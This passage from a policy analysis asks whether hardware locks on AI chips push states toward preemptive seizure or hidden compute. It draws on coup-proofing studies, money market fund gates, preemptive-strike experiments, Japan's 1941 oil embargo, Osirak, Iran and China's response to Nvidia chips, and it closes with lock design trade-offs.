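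The type of force also seems to matter. New militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. De Bruin's case studies only partly fit this pattern. Rulers in Sierra Leone and Cuba created militarised police and stayed in power, and soldiers overthrew Modibo Keita of Mali, who had built up a militia. But soldiers also overthrew Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana, who had created a presidential guard.

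De Bruin attributes the extra attempts to resentment. In *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021), a summary of the book, she argues that counterbalancing can anger the military enough to provoke new attempts, even as it makes them harder to carry out. The leader in the announced-lock example, by contrast, has no grievance and acts only because the odds are about to fall. A rise in attempts during the first year fits both explanations. If resentment is the main cause, installing a lock faster would do little good, and keyholders would have to consider how humiliating the lock would seem to the people losing control of the chips.

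Counterbalancing does not seem to make coup attempts more violent. *Will there be blood?* (De Bruin 2019) examined 377 attempts between 1950 and 2017, just under half of which caused any deaths, and found that attempts against rulers who had counterbalanced were no more violent than others. In her book, however, De Bruin finds that an armed rival force makes a coup attempt more likely to escalate into civil war. She contrasts a bloodless coup in the Dominican Republic in 1963 with one there in 1965 that led to a civil war.

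These two findings are compatible because a few wars can cause most of the deaths. Suppose that 98 of 100 coup attempts kill ten people each and the other two lead to civil wars that kill 10,000 each. The two wars then account for about 95% of the deaths. A lock might similarly make most seizures fail quietly but a few escalate, because it gives both the seizing state and its opponents time to gather forces.

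Other researchers have reached different conclusions about counterbalancing, and *Coup-proofing* (Jin, 2024) reviews the disagreement. Jonathan Powell found in 2012 that the number of ground combat organisations had no significant relationship with coup attempts or their outcomes, but that the presence of paramilitary forces made attempts both rarer and less likely to succeed. Böhmelt and Pilster found in 2015 that the risk of a coup starts to rise once a country has more than two equally strong military organisations. In a review of De Bruin's book, Jerg Gutmann reports that his own research also left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups, but he would have liked to see whether her results on coup success hold under other measures. The results therefore depend heavily on how researchers count rival forces, and the finding that attempts rise in the first year deserves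 only moderate confidence.

The analogy with compute is closest when a general or minister planning the seizure would have to move against the government. De Bruin has data on 110 countries over fifty years, but she studies traditional military coups, mostly in countries where norms against them are weaker than in the United States. Her data don't cover leaders who extend their own power illegally. A president who ordered police into the data centres would already command the police, and would have less to fear from failure than a colonel who might be executed.

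Timing may also affect how the army reacts. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines why some dictators manage to counterbalance despite a significant risk of military retaliation, focusing on the period after failed coups. A failed coup might give a ruler a chance to do this because the most dangerous officers may be dead, in prison or in exile. By the same logic, the safest time for a state to accept a lock might be just after a failed attempt to seize its compute.

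### Withdrawals from money market funds

A money market fund pools investors' cash and lends it for short periods to companies, banks or governments. Investors treat it much like a bank account and expect to be able to withdraw their money on any working day. After a run on these funds in 2008, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules in 2014 that took full effect in 2016. If a fund's cash and the assets it could turn into cash within a week (its "weekly liquid assets") fell below 30% of its total assets, its board could charge a withdrawal fee of up to 2% or suspend withdrawals for up to ten business days. Regulators call such a suspension a gate.

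In the blog post *Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs* (2014), Cipriani, Martin and two other economists thought that an option to suspend withdrawals, known as a gate, could start a run as well as prevent one. Researchers had traditionally seen suspension as a way to prevent runs, because patient depositors have less reason to withdraw if a bank can stop paying out before it runs out of money.

Cipriani and colleagues model a fund in which some investors learn that the assets may have suffered a shock, but find out only later how bad it is. In some situations, these investors would wait for the news if the fund could not impose gates or fees, because they could still leave if the news was bad, but they withdraw at once if the fund can impose them.

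Suppose leaving the fund early costs an investor $1 in lost interest. If the news is bad, an investor who can still leave loses $5, and one trapped by the gate loses $20. Without a gate, leaving early makes sense only if the chance of bad news is above 20% (1 ÷ 5). With a gate that always closes on bad news, the threshold drops to 5% (1 ÷ 20). If the chance is between 5% and 20%, investors leave early only because the gate exists.

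A fund could promise its investors never to use the gate, but the promise would be hard to believe. Cipriani and colleagues show that once a crisis has begun, imposing a gate or fee can be the best choice for a fund that cares only about its own investors. This possibility provokes preemptive runs, which may harm others who had no part in the decision. A promise by keyholders never to withhold licences would be just as hard to believe if withholding them would plainly serve the keyholders' interests in a crisis.

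The Investment Company Institute (ICI), the funds' trade association, grants in *“Preemptive Runs” and Money Market Fund Gates and Fees* that the theoretical insight is interesting but doubts that it would hold in practice.

In March 2020, as the pandemic shook financial markets, investors took about 30% of the money out of institutional prime funds within two weeks. These funds serve companies and other large investors and lend mostly to private borrowers. The economist Lei Li and colleagues found that withdrawals were heavier from funds with fewer weekly liquid assets, which were closer to the point at which a gate on withdrawals became possible. They concluded that the prospect of gates and fees might have made the run worse, although no fund imposed a gate.

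The threshold gave investors a reason to watch one another, because each withdrawal brought the fund closer to a gate for those who stayed. A fund that starts with 40% of its assets liquid and pays all withdrawals from them reaches the 30% threshold once investors have taken out about 14% of its total assets. A fund that starts at 35% reaches it after about 7%.

However, it is unclear how much of the outflow the gate caused. Investors would worry about a fund short of liquid assets even without a gate, because it might have to sell other holdings at a loss. In March 2020, frightened investors were also moving into government debt regardless of any rule. The SEC nevertheless acted on the evidence in July 2023, when it abolished the gates and stopped tying fees to funds' liquid assets. It also raised the minimum share of weekly liquid assets from 30% to 50% and required institutional prime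 funds to charge a fee, in most cases, on days when net withdrawals exceed 5% of their assets.

An investor who fears the gate is in a similar position to a state that fears its next licence will not arrive. Both can act now but may be unable to when they most want to. But an investor can leave a fund legally, in minutes and almost for free, whereas a state that seized its data centres would face sanctions and hostile neighbours. If leaving early in the example cost $10 instead of $1, the gate would cause a run only if the chance of bad news was above 50%. Governments would therefore probably act less readily than investors do.

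### Preemptive strikes in the laboratory

In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) designed a game to test whether fear alone makes people attack. Two players can each attack the other. Attacking costs the attacker a little and the victim much more, so both players do best if neither attacks. A significant proportion of participants attacked anyway.

The researchers could separate fear from spite by comparing this game with a version in which only one player can strike. That player has nothing to fear, so an attack in this version suggests spite. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), which used the game with 176 participants, confirmed the earlier finding that fear promotes attacks and spite does not, since people who would have left a defenceless opponent alone attacked one who could hit back.

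Simunovic's thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, argues that people will pay to protect what they have even when they have no good reason to expect an attack. This goes further than Schelling's model, in which calculating players hold back unless the initial risk of an attack is large enough. Real participants create that risk themselves by attacking out of fear. Suppose an attacker loses 1, while the victim loses 10 and can no longer strike. A calculating player should then attack if the chance of being attacked is above 10%. Once more than a tenth of players attack out of fear, the fear is justified, and even calm players have a reason to attack.

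Later experiments have tried to make the game more like conflicts between groups. In *What Makes People Go to War?*, Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk trace preemptive aggression between groups to defensive intentions, in line with the earlier results. But in the first of three experiments with a group version of the game, Song (2023), in *Preemptive Strikes or not*, found that participants who faced a potential threat felt intense fear, but also hope, and were no more or less likely to strike. A frightened government might likewise do nothing if it still hoped the crisis would pass.

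Greed could also make group decisions more aggressive. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, note that earlier studies found people to be greedier when they belong to a group. If so, a cabinet might attack for gain when an individual would attack only out of fear.

These games are more like a crisis in which two states might unlock their chips than like an early seizure. They show that some people will attack merely because the other side can, which supports Schelling's worry about mutual fear. But the participants risked only small sums and had only a few minutes to think, whereas a government would have more time, as well as advisers and allies. The games also had no equivalent of an approaching lock. In a closer test, researchers would tell one player that the power to attack would end after a certain round, and compare that player's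 behaviour with that of someone who had no such warning.

### Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

Japan bought most of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Japan could then buy American oil only if officials in Washington released the money, and they released none. Historians still disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a complete embargo. Britain imposed its own restrictions, as did the Dutch authorities, who controlled the oilfields of the East Indies.

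Japan had enough oil in stock for roughly 18 months to two years, so the embargo would take time to disarm it. In October, Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval general staff, told his colleagues that the navy was burning 400 tons of oil an hour. The government had already decided in September to finish preparing for war while it kept negotiating, and in early November it gave its diplomats until the end of the month. In December, Japanese forces attacked Pearl Harbor, Malaya and the Philippines within hours of each other, and they later seized the oilfields of Borneo and Sumatra.

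On the simplest reading, Japan's leaders went to war while they still had the fuel to fight. The United States offered to lift its oil embargo if Japan withdrew its troops from China, but the Japanese army refused. The keyholders of a compute lock could repeat the American mistake if they withheld licences and would renew them only on terms the other government could not accept.

Yet Japan's leaders had planned to expand southward before the embargo. They adopted the policy in July 1940, and a conference before the emperor accepted the risk of war with Britain and the United States on 2 July 1941, more than three weeks before Roosevelt froze Japan's assets. The United States had also begun a shipbuilding programme, and Japanese naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength in 1941 to about 30% in 1944. Even with a steady supply of American oil, Japan would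 have had a motive to fight before its relative strength declined.

The embargo probably affected when Japan went to war more than it affected Japan's ambitions. Timing still matters for compute, because an earlier power grab leaves others less time to prepare, though it may also come before the attacker is ready. We can't know from a single case how avoidable the war would have been without the embargo.

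Japan had to conquer foreign territory to replace the oil it had lost, whereas a state with data centres on its own soil already has the chips. Chips are not used up like fuel, but their licences expire. A state with three months of valid licences left would be in Japan's position for those three months, because the time it had left to act would shrink each day.

### The French nuclear test of April 1961

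Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012) recounts that France was preparing its fourth nuclear test in Algeria in April 1961 when four French generals launched a coup to try to keep Algeria under French rule. France exploded the device on 25 April, while the revolt was collapsing. Some writers have wondered whether the government hurried the test to keep the bomb out of the generals' hands. The political scientist Bruno Tertrais wrote a monograph on the episode, and RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) introduces another study that takes up the question.

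The best evidence for haste is a remark by Yves Rocard, a physicist in the French bomb programme. The website Cockpit DZ quotes him as saying that the team neglected elementary weather precautions and did not make sure its measurements would succeed, because the aim was "to rid the site of any atomic bomb" and make it less interesting to the rebels. Cockpit DZ also reports that technicians went ahead despite bad weather that could spoil the scientific results. The website is not a strong source, and people's accounts of their motives can change over time, but it is hard to see why a scientist would invent this reason for having run a poor experiment.

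However, the government had planned the test before the revolt began. Jadaliyya's *An Atomic “Adventure” in Empire Algeria, April 1961* dates the second test to 1 April 1960 and the third to 27 December, so a fourth in the spring of 1961 roughly fit the earlier pace. Both accounts may be correct. France may have planned a test for about that time and then fired the device in poor conditions because of the revolt. In that case, the government brought the explosion forward by days at most.

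If it did, it acted under a form of use-it-or-lose-it pressure. But it was the bomb's lawful owner, and it gave up part of the test's scientific value to keep the device from its enemies. A government that feared a faction was about to storm its data centres might disable the chips for the same reason.

The episode also counts in favour of locks. Officials had reason to hurry because they could not be sure the generals would be unable to use the device. If a lock would have taken the generals months to bypass, the government could have waited for better weather and put down the revolt first.

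### Before the barrier works

Historians write about the Japanese and French cases because something dramatic happened, so these cases are weak evidence of how often people act early. A fair count would also include embargoes that led to no war and revolts in which governments left their weapons alone. De Bruin's data are more useful because they cover years with and without coup attempts. Her book also includes rulers who failed, whereas many earlier studies concentrated on those who stayed in power.

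Even her results are consistent with coup attempts being rare. Suppose that a ruler normally has a 3% chance of facing a coup attempt in a given year and that creating a rival force doubles the odds. The chance rises to about 6%, so about 94 out of 100 such rulers would face no attempt that year. Similarly, an approaching lock could provoke some seizures even if seizures remained rare, as preemptive wars are in Reiter's count.

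How much people risk by acting early seems to explain much of the variation. Investors, who give up only a little interest, left the funds in large numbers. Officers may lose their lives, and the risk of a coup attempt rose only somewhat when a rival force was created. Comparisons between such different groups are only suggestive, but they fit the announced-lock example, in which a large enough loss from failure stops the leader from acting. A government seizing compute at home would risk far more than an investor, but perhaps less than an officer attempting a coup.

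In both the coup data and Japan's case, the pressure to act was greatest before the barrier took full effect. Coup attempts rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. Japan went to war after the embargo began, while its ships still had fuel. The dangerous period can therefore begin before a lock is installed, as in the announced-lock example, or continue after the keyholders stop signing, while the old licences are still valid.

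Money market funds suggest that a barrier can also provoke early action long after it is installed. Fund boards had been able to impose gates, which suspend withdrawals, for more than three years before the run of March 2020, and investors had mostly accepted them. Investors ran when a crisis made it likely that boards would use the gates. A rival armed force obstructs coup plotters all the time, but a barrier that someone can close at will creates a new dangerous period whenever people expect it to close. Installing a compute lock quickly would shorten the first such period, but each acute dispute with the keyholders could start another.

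## Evidence on whether restrictions drive states to build hidden capacity

A lock slows down only the chips that carry it. A government that may need a lot of computing power quickly, and does not trust the keyholders to permit it, has a reason to have some unlocked chips. It might hold back older chips when the agreement begins, buy unlocked ones abroad or build factories to make its own. These chips are hidden capacity if the government also hides them from other states.

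No government has yet had to decide whether to hide chips to keep them out of a shared lock. The closest evidence comes from states that lost nuclear facilities to bombing or sabotage, and from China's reaction to American chips it suspected of containing an off-switch.

### How a lock makes hidden chips more valuable

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forbidden project needs 3 million chip-days of computing. A state has 300,000 locked chips and would need 90 days to free them. The computing would then take 10 days, so the project would finish on day 100. The other keyholders would probably know about it from the start.

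A hidden stock of 30,000 chips could do the same work in 100 days, as long as the locked fleet would take, and a larger stock would finish sooner. With 60,000 hidden chips, the work would take 50 days. The other keyholders would also have no seizure to notice.

The hidden chips are so useful because of the lock. Without it, adding 60,000 chips to the state's 300,000 would shorten the project from 10 days to a little over eight. With the lock, the same chips shorten it from 100 days to 50.

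A longer lock lowers the number of hidden chips that the state needs to match its locked fleet.

| Days to free the locked chips | Days to finish with the locked fleet | Hidden chips that would take equally long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 300,000 |
| 30 | 40 | 75,000 |
| 90 | 100 | 30,000 |
| 190 | 200 | 15,000 |
| 290 | 300 | 10,000 |

Lengthening the lock doesn't change how fast the hidden chips work. A stock of 10,000 needs 300 days regardless of the rest of the fleet, and the state is always slower than it would be with no lock. But a longer lock can change which route the state prefers. With 15,000 hidden chips and a 90-day lock, the state finishes sooner by seizing its locked fleet (100 days) than by using the hidden chips (200 days). If the keyholders lengthen the lock to 290 days, the hidden chips become the quicker route.

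The other keyholders could then have less warning. They have about 100 days to respond to an open seizure under the 90-day lock. If a hidden project takes 200 days, they have 140 days to respond if they discover it on day 60, but only 50 if they discover it on day 150. The keyholders' ability to find hidden chips therefore limits how much a longer lock helps.

Hiding chips is also expensive and risky. At an assumed $30,000 each, 30,000 chips would cost $900 million before buildings and electricity, and they would soon be out of date. Discovery might also end the agreement and bring sanctions. A large state could afford the expense, so its decision would depend mostly on the risk of being caught and on whether it could get the same insurance legally, for instance from a declared reserve.

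### Iraq after the Osirak strike

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Israel's leaders feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. Iraq's response is the best-documented case of a government moving a weapons programme out of sight after losing a visible facility.

Iraq's Osirak reactor was already under controls that somewhat resembled a compute lock. Iraq had accepted French technicians on the site, cameras, and visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. France had also promised to withhold fuel if Iraq misused the reactor, as Bennett Ramberg recounts in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. France could withhold fuel much as a keyholder can refuse to sign the next licence.

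Cheating under these controls would have been hard. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), Dan Reiter calculates that diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken some 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool. The reactor would also have used extra fuel, which the French would have noticed.

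*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concludes from Iraqi sources that the attack on the Osirak reactor set off a covert weapons programme. Saddam Hussein had long wanted a bomb, but before the attack Iraq had no organisation, staff or budget dedicated to building one. Three months after the attack, he brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading nuclear physicist he had imprisoned, to work on the secret programme.

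Reiter reports that Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, which would be more than 17 times the staff and 25 times the money. These figures are rough, and it is unclear which years the two budgets cover. +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi* quotes the journalist Bob Woodward's lower figure of 5,000 people for the covert programme, which would still be more than a tenfold increase in staff.

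Iraq hid this programme while remaining a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Jafar advised Saddam against leaving the treaty: "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while the real work continued elsewhere. According to Reiter, the Soviet intelligence service taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their new facilities.

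Iraq's deception worked for a decade. In 1991, American and allied aircraft bombed the country's known nuclear sites. Richard Betts's *The Osirak Fallacy* recounts that UN inspectors who arrived after the war found a huge weapons infrastructure that Western intelligence had known nothing about. A government could similarly sign a compute treaty and welcome inspectors to its declared data centres while running others in secret.

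#### The argument that the strike worked

Jeremy Tamsett has made the best case for the opposing view, according to Reiter. Tamsett credits the strike for the fact that Iraq still had no bomb by 1991. He argues that without the reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium instead of making plutonium, and could not overcome the engineering and supply problems. In *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), American intelligence analysts took a middle position, calling the strike a significant setback that had probably not changed Iraq's long-term ambitions.

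Much of the dispute concerns how much plutonium Osirak could have produced. Tamsett assumed 25 kilograms a year, enough for five bombs of the most sophisticated design at about 5 kilograms each. But the Israelis had estimated 8 kilograms a year, the French 4 and the Iraqis 2. On the Iraqi estimate, the reactor would have needed two and a half years to make enough for one bomb, while inspectors watched and France could have cut off its fuel.

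Reiter also thinks Tamsett underrates the secret programme. By August 1990, Iraq had one working centrifuge for enriching uranium and planned to build 1,000. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. Iraqi scientists had not yet solved several bomb design problems, so Reiter doubts that Iraq would have had a weapon by 1991 with or without the strike.

Braut-Hegghammer accepts part of Tamsett's case, finding that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, and she calls the covert programme grossly inefficient. Yet that programme had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapon within ten years, and it ended only because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. The strike probably slowed Iraq on the visible route, but inspectors and a foreign supplier could have blocked that route anyway, and nobody outside Iraq could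 block the hidden one.

#### Did the bombing or the controls drive Iraq into hiding?

The lesson for a compute lock depends on whether Iraq hid its nuclear programme because Israel had bombed the reactor or because the earlier controls were too tight. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Iraq was subject to inspections and a French veto over fuel for years without organising a secret programme, and organised one only after the bombing. This suggests that controls alone need not drive a state to build hidden capacity.

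Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later left the country, gave a different explanation. In an interview that Reiter quotes, he said the IAEA's restrictions were so tight that Iraq decided to build a small secret reactor. His account would be direct evidence that inspection encourages hiding, but former colleagues and a weapons inspector have accused him of exaggerating. Reiter thinks Iraq probably began the secret reactor only because Osirak had been destroyed. Iraq started the project in 1985, after France declined to rebuild Osirak, and had essentially abandoned it by 1988.

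Reiter concedes that successful inspections might eventually have pushed Iraq towards secrecy anyway, but he argues that the strike did so, probably sooner. We cannot tell from the Iraqi record what would have happened under inspections alone, because the strike intervened.

Iraq may also have been an unusual case. Braut-Hegghammer warned against using Iraq to predict how another state would respond to a similar attack (reported in Carpenter and Grufman, 2011, *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to*). Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that countries have seldom attacked nuclear facilities, so there are few other cases to compare.

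### Iran's open escalation and Syria's silence

Iran responded to sabotage by openly expanding its nuclear programme. On 11 April 2021, an explosion cut the power to its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and Iran blamed Israel. Two days later, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, up from 20%, and it began within the week. IAEA inspectors confirmed the new level soon afterwards. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%, but most of the enrichment work needed to get there is already done at 60%.

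The speed of the announcement suggests that the sabotage determined its timing, but the sabotage may not explain the underlying policy. Iran had already started enriching to 20% in January 2021, under a law that its parliament passed after the assassination of a senior nuclear scientist. Five days before the explosion, talks had opened in Vienna on reviving the nuclear agreement that the United States left in 2018, and a visible advance gave Iran something to bargain with. A state with locked chips might likewise respond to pressure by announcing a new domestic chip factory, because a secret one would give it no leverage until others learned of it.

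Nuclear latency, the ability to build a weapon quickly, can in theory deter a state's enemies from putting pressure on it. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026), a study of Iran from 2023 to mid-2025, explains that it can also invite a preventive attack. Suspicion about hidden work made Iran's position more dangerous. According to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, American officials maintained that Iran had not resumed work on a weapon since 2003, while Israeli officials grew more worried. In October 2024, Israel destroyed a building at Parchin after signs that Iran had allegedly restarted research on high explosives. By February 2025, intelligence reports apparently described Iranian scientists exploring a faster and cruder way to make a bomb.

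In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. By then, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the inspectors left in early July. By November 2025, they had returned to some undamaged sites but not to the bombed enrichment plants, and the IAEA could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was.

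Once outsiders lost access, they could no longer tell whether Iran was rebuilding in secret. That uncertainty alone was a problem for a government deciding whether to strike again. If keyholders responded to a suspected violation by disabling a state's data centres, they could likewise lose their view of the rest of its compute.

Syria is the main case in which a state is not known to have rebuilt after an attack. In September 2007, Israel destroyed a reactor at Al Kibar that Syria had built with North Korean help and never declared. Ramberg concludes from this case that force can end a country's nuclear ambitions if the country lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild.

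Syria may have had other reasons for not trying again. Civil war broke out in 2011, and the government lost control of the area around the reactor. The absence of evidence for a second attempt is also weaker proof than it looks, because Syria let inspectors visit the site only once, in 2008, after clearing away the ruins.

Al Kibar also shows that a state may hide a facility without having been attacked first. Syria may have learned from Osirak, as Reiter thinks Iraq, Iran and North Korea did, or it may have known that other countries would object. Because Syria had hidden the reactor, Israel faced a deadline once it found it. BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* notes that Israel struck both the Iraqi and the Syrian reactors shortly before they would have started up, since bombing a fuelled reactor risked spreading fallout. A government that discovered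 a hidden data centre might feel the same urgency if it believed a dangerous project was nearly complete.

The contrast between Iraq and Syria suggests that states are most likely to build hidden capacity when they can make their own replacements. Most countries have to import AI chips, so if they lost their supply, their hidden capacity would be limited to the chips they had already stored. China would be in a much stronger position because it has its own chip industry.

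All these cases probably overstate how strongly a lock would push states to build hidden capacity. Israel and the United States destroyed what Iraq, Syria and Iran had spent years building. A lock leaves the state with chips that work for most purposes, and the state may have agreed to it in return for something. The French fuel veto resembles a lock more than any of the bombings do, but Iraq's response to it is the least certain part of the record.

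### China's suspicion of American chips

China's dispute with Nvidia is more direct evidence about the fear of remote off-switches. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating its chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or kill switches.

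The Chip Security Act was introduced in Congress in May 2025. As first drafted, it would give exporters six months to ensure that advanced chips could verify their location, and would require them to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with. Officials would also study whether to require further security mechanisms. The bill included no off-switch, but a Chinese buyer could easily see it as a first step towards one, especially as Bill Foster, a cosponsor, was also planning a licensing bill.

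Chinese officials soon discouraged purchases. By August 2025, they had reportedly urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, the regulator reportedly told large technology firms to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. By November, officials had reportedly told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese chips.

#### Other reasons to buy Chinese chips

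Fear of an off-switch does not explain all of this, because China would have been building its own AI chips in 2025 even if nobody in Washington had proposed a lock. In 2014 it set up a national fund to invest in its chip industry, and in May 2024 it launched a third round worth about 344 billion yuan (some $47 billion), more than a year before the regulator summoned Nvidia.

Export controls gave China another reason to reduce its reliance on American chips. From October 2022, the United States blocked sales of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. In April 2025, it also stopped sales of the H20, then said in July that they could resume. Chinese buyers therefore knew that the United States could cut off their supply even without special hardware in the chips.

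A government that expects new export controls has reason to stockpile foreign chips while it can, because chips already in its data centres will keep working. If it expects a remote off-switch, it has reason to avoid a stockpile, because all the chips could be disabled at the same time. Beijing discouraged companies from buying foreign chips that many of them wanted and could legally get, which fits fear of an off-switch better than fear of export controls.

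Protectionism would explain it equally well. Turning companies away from Nvidia guarantees customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, and a security warning is a convenient justification. According to press reports, Chinese officials were also offended by US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's talk of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

China's handling of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, suggests that Beijing does not firmly believe Nvidia's chips have kill switches. After Washington agreed to allow H200 sales, Chinese customs officers were reportedly turning the chips away in mid-January 2026, but Beijing had reportedly approved a first batch by the end of the month. If Beijing were sure that Nvidia could disable its chips, it would have little reason to want better ones from the company, though it might still accept the risk for private firms while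 keeping the chips out of government systems.

On this evidence, suspicion of an off-switch probably gave China another reason for a policy it already had. The size of its effect is unknown, because the security warnings, export controls and subsidies all encouraged the same policy.

China's response was also mostly public. Chinese companies advertise their AI chips, and officials want foreigners to know the country can do without Nvidia. No American lock would cover these chips, but they are not hidden. They could become hidden later if China joined a shared lock and declared only some of them, since a country that makes its own chips can more easily misreport how many it has.

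Location checks have moved beyond the proposal stage. Nvidia now plans to require some overseas cloud providers to run location software, and the Chip Security Act may pass as part of the annual defence bill. If fear of foreign control drives Chinese purchases, buyers should become warier of chips with this software and more willing to pay for older ones without it. The software should make little difference if industrial policy is the main cause.

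### Finding undeclared data centres

A state's temptation to hide chips depends partly on how likely others are to find them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines what it would take to enforce an agreement on AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that monitors could control the chips they know about and could track new ones from the factory, because so few companies can make them. They expect enforcement to fail first at finding existing chips that a state has not declared.

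Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Smaller ones look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. In the test behind this figure, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below that. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the figure comes from this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

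The estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. If a state is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors could not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. The 30,000 chips that matched a locked fleet in the example above are well within that range.

Sales records can narrow the search. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Those would be enough for more than 30 stocks of 30,000 chips, though one state is unlikely to hold them all.

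If monitors could track every new chip, a state would have to build up its hidden stock before the agreement took effect. States would then have a reason to hide chips, as well as to seize them, in the years between the announcement of a lock and its installation. Keyholders could reduce this risk by starting to register chips long before they agreed on the lock.

Hidden compute would also weaken the threat of sabotage, which some strategists rely on to deter a bid for dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that such threats preserve peace only if states can observe each other's AI projects. It says visibility is probably high today because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change.

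Better AI software would make the search harder by reducing the computing a dangerous project needs. If the project in the example shrank from 3 million chip-days to 1 million, about 11,000 hidden chips would match a fleet locked for 90 days. With a 290-day lock, about 3,400 would be enough, which is far too few for satellites to find reliably.

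## How the design of a lock changes the incentive to move first

Governments negotiating a lock can decide how much notice states get, how long the lock holds, whom it binds and what happens when the keyholders disagree. Each decision changes what a state could gain by moving first, and a change that reduces one danger often increases another. There is no working lock to study, so the evidence comes from reasoning about incentives, invented numbers and governments' experience with locks on nuclear weapons.

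| Design choice | Danger it reduces | Danger it increases |
|---|---|---|
| New chips that arrive locked | Early seizure | Hoarding of older chips, and a longer wait for full protection |
| A longer delay | Open seizure, if others can now respond in time | Hidden capacity |
| Equal locks and joint release | A crisis race to unlock | Release of everyone's chips after a false alarm |
| Longer licences | Disputes over renewal | Use of seized chips before their licences run out |
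| Extension by a single keyholder | Extortion by one keyholder | Secret use of outdated rules |
| Emergency exceptions | Unlocking at the first sign of trouble | False claims of an emergency |
| A declared reserve | A crisis race to unlock | A power grab that uses the reserve |
| Power to disable chips | Seizure once the power exists | Seizure before it exists, and extortion |
| Benefits for states that stay locked | Early seizure and hidden capacity | Misuse of the benefits by a leader who never breaks the lock |

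### Notice

As the announced-lock example showed, the dangerous period runs from the announcement until the lock takes effect. Keyholders could shorten it by locking chips that states already own. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes an off-switch in firmware, the basic software built into a chip, as the fastest kind to deploy because it uses security hardware that chips already have. If a supplier sent out such an update without warning, it would bypass the consent that a shared lock needs from the states it binds, and it would confirm the fears that Chinese officials voiced about American chips.

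The same paper's more secure design is for upcoming generations of chips, which would arrive already locked. A state could not seize unlocked versions of these chips, because none would exist. Its older chips would stay unlocked but gradually matter less.

A gradual loss of power is less likely to provoke a state than a sudden one. By Powell's formula, cutting the chance of a successful seizure from 60% to 30% at once would provoke a state if seizing destroyed less than about 23% of the stakes. If the cut came in six steps of 5 points each, each step would provoke the state only if seizing destroyed less than about 5%. After each step, the state could wait a little longer and still seize with nearly the same odds, so modest concessions could keep it waiting. But plenty of unlocked chips would remain for longer, and states would have time to hoard the last unlocked generation.

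States will also consider how the rules might change after the lock takes effect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a "ratchet", under which the rules can only become more permissive. New chips might start with a ban on all large computations and gain exceptions as keyholders learned which computations were safe. A state under such a lock could expect its position to improve, which would make waiting more attractive. But the keyholders could not tighten the rules if a new danger appeared, and might be unable to make owners repair a security flaw.

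### Length

A lock that is too short can provoke a seizure without protecting anyone. This could happen in the earlier case, where a state needs 30 days of unrestricted computing and the others need 90 days to respond, if the leader wrongly believes the others need only 45.

| Length of lock | What the leader expects from a later seizure | What would actually happen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | Success | Success |
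| 40 days | Failure | Success |
| 70 days | Failure | Failure |

The 40-day lock is the worst of the three because it gives the leader a reason to seize the chips before it takes effect, yet it would not stop a later seizure. Any lock between 15 and 60 days has this problem.

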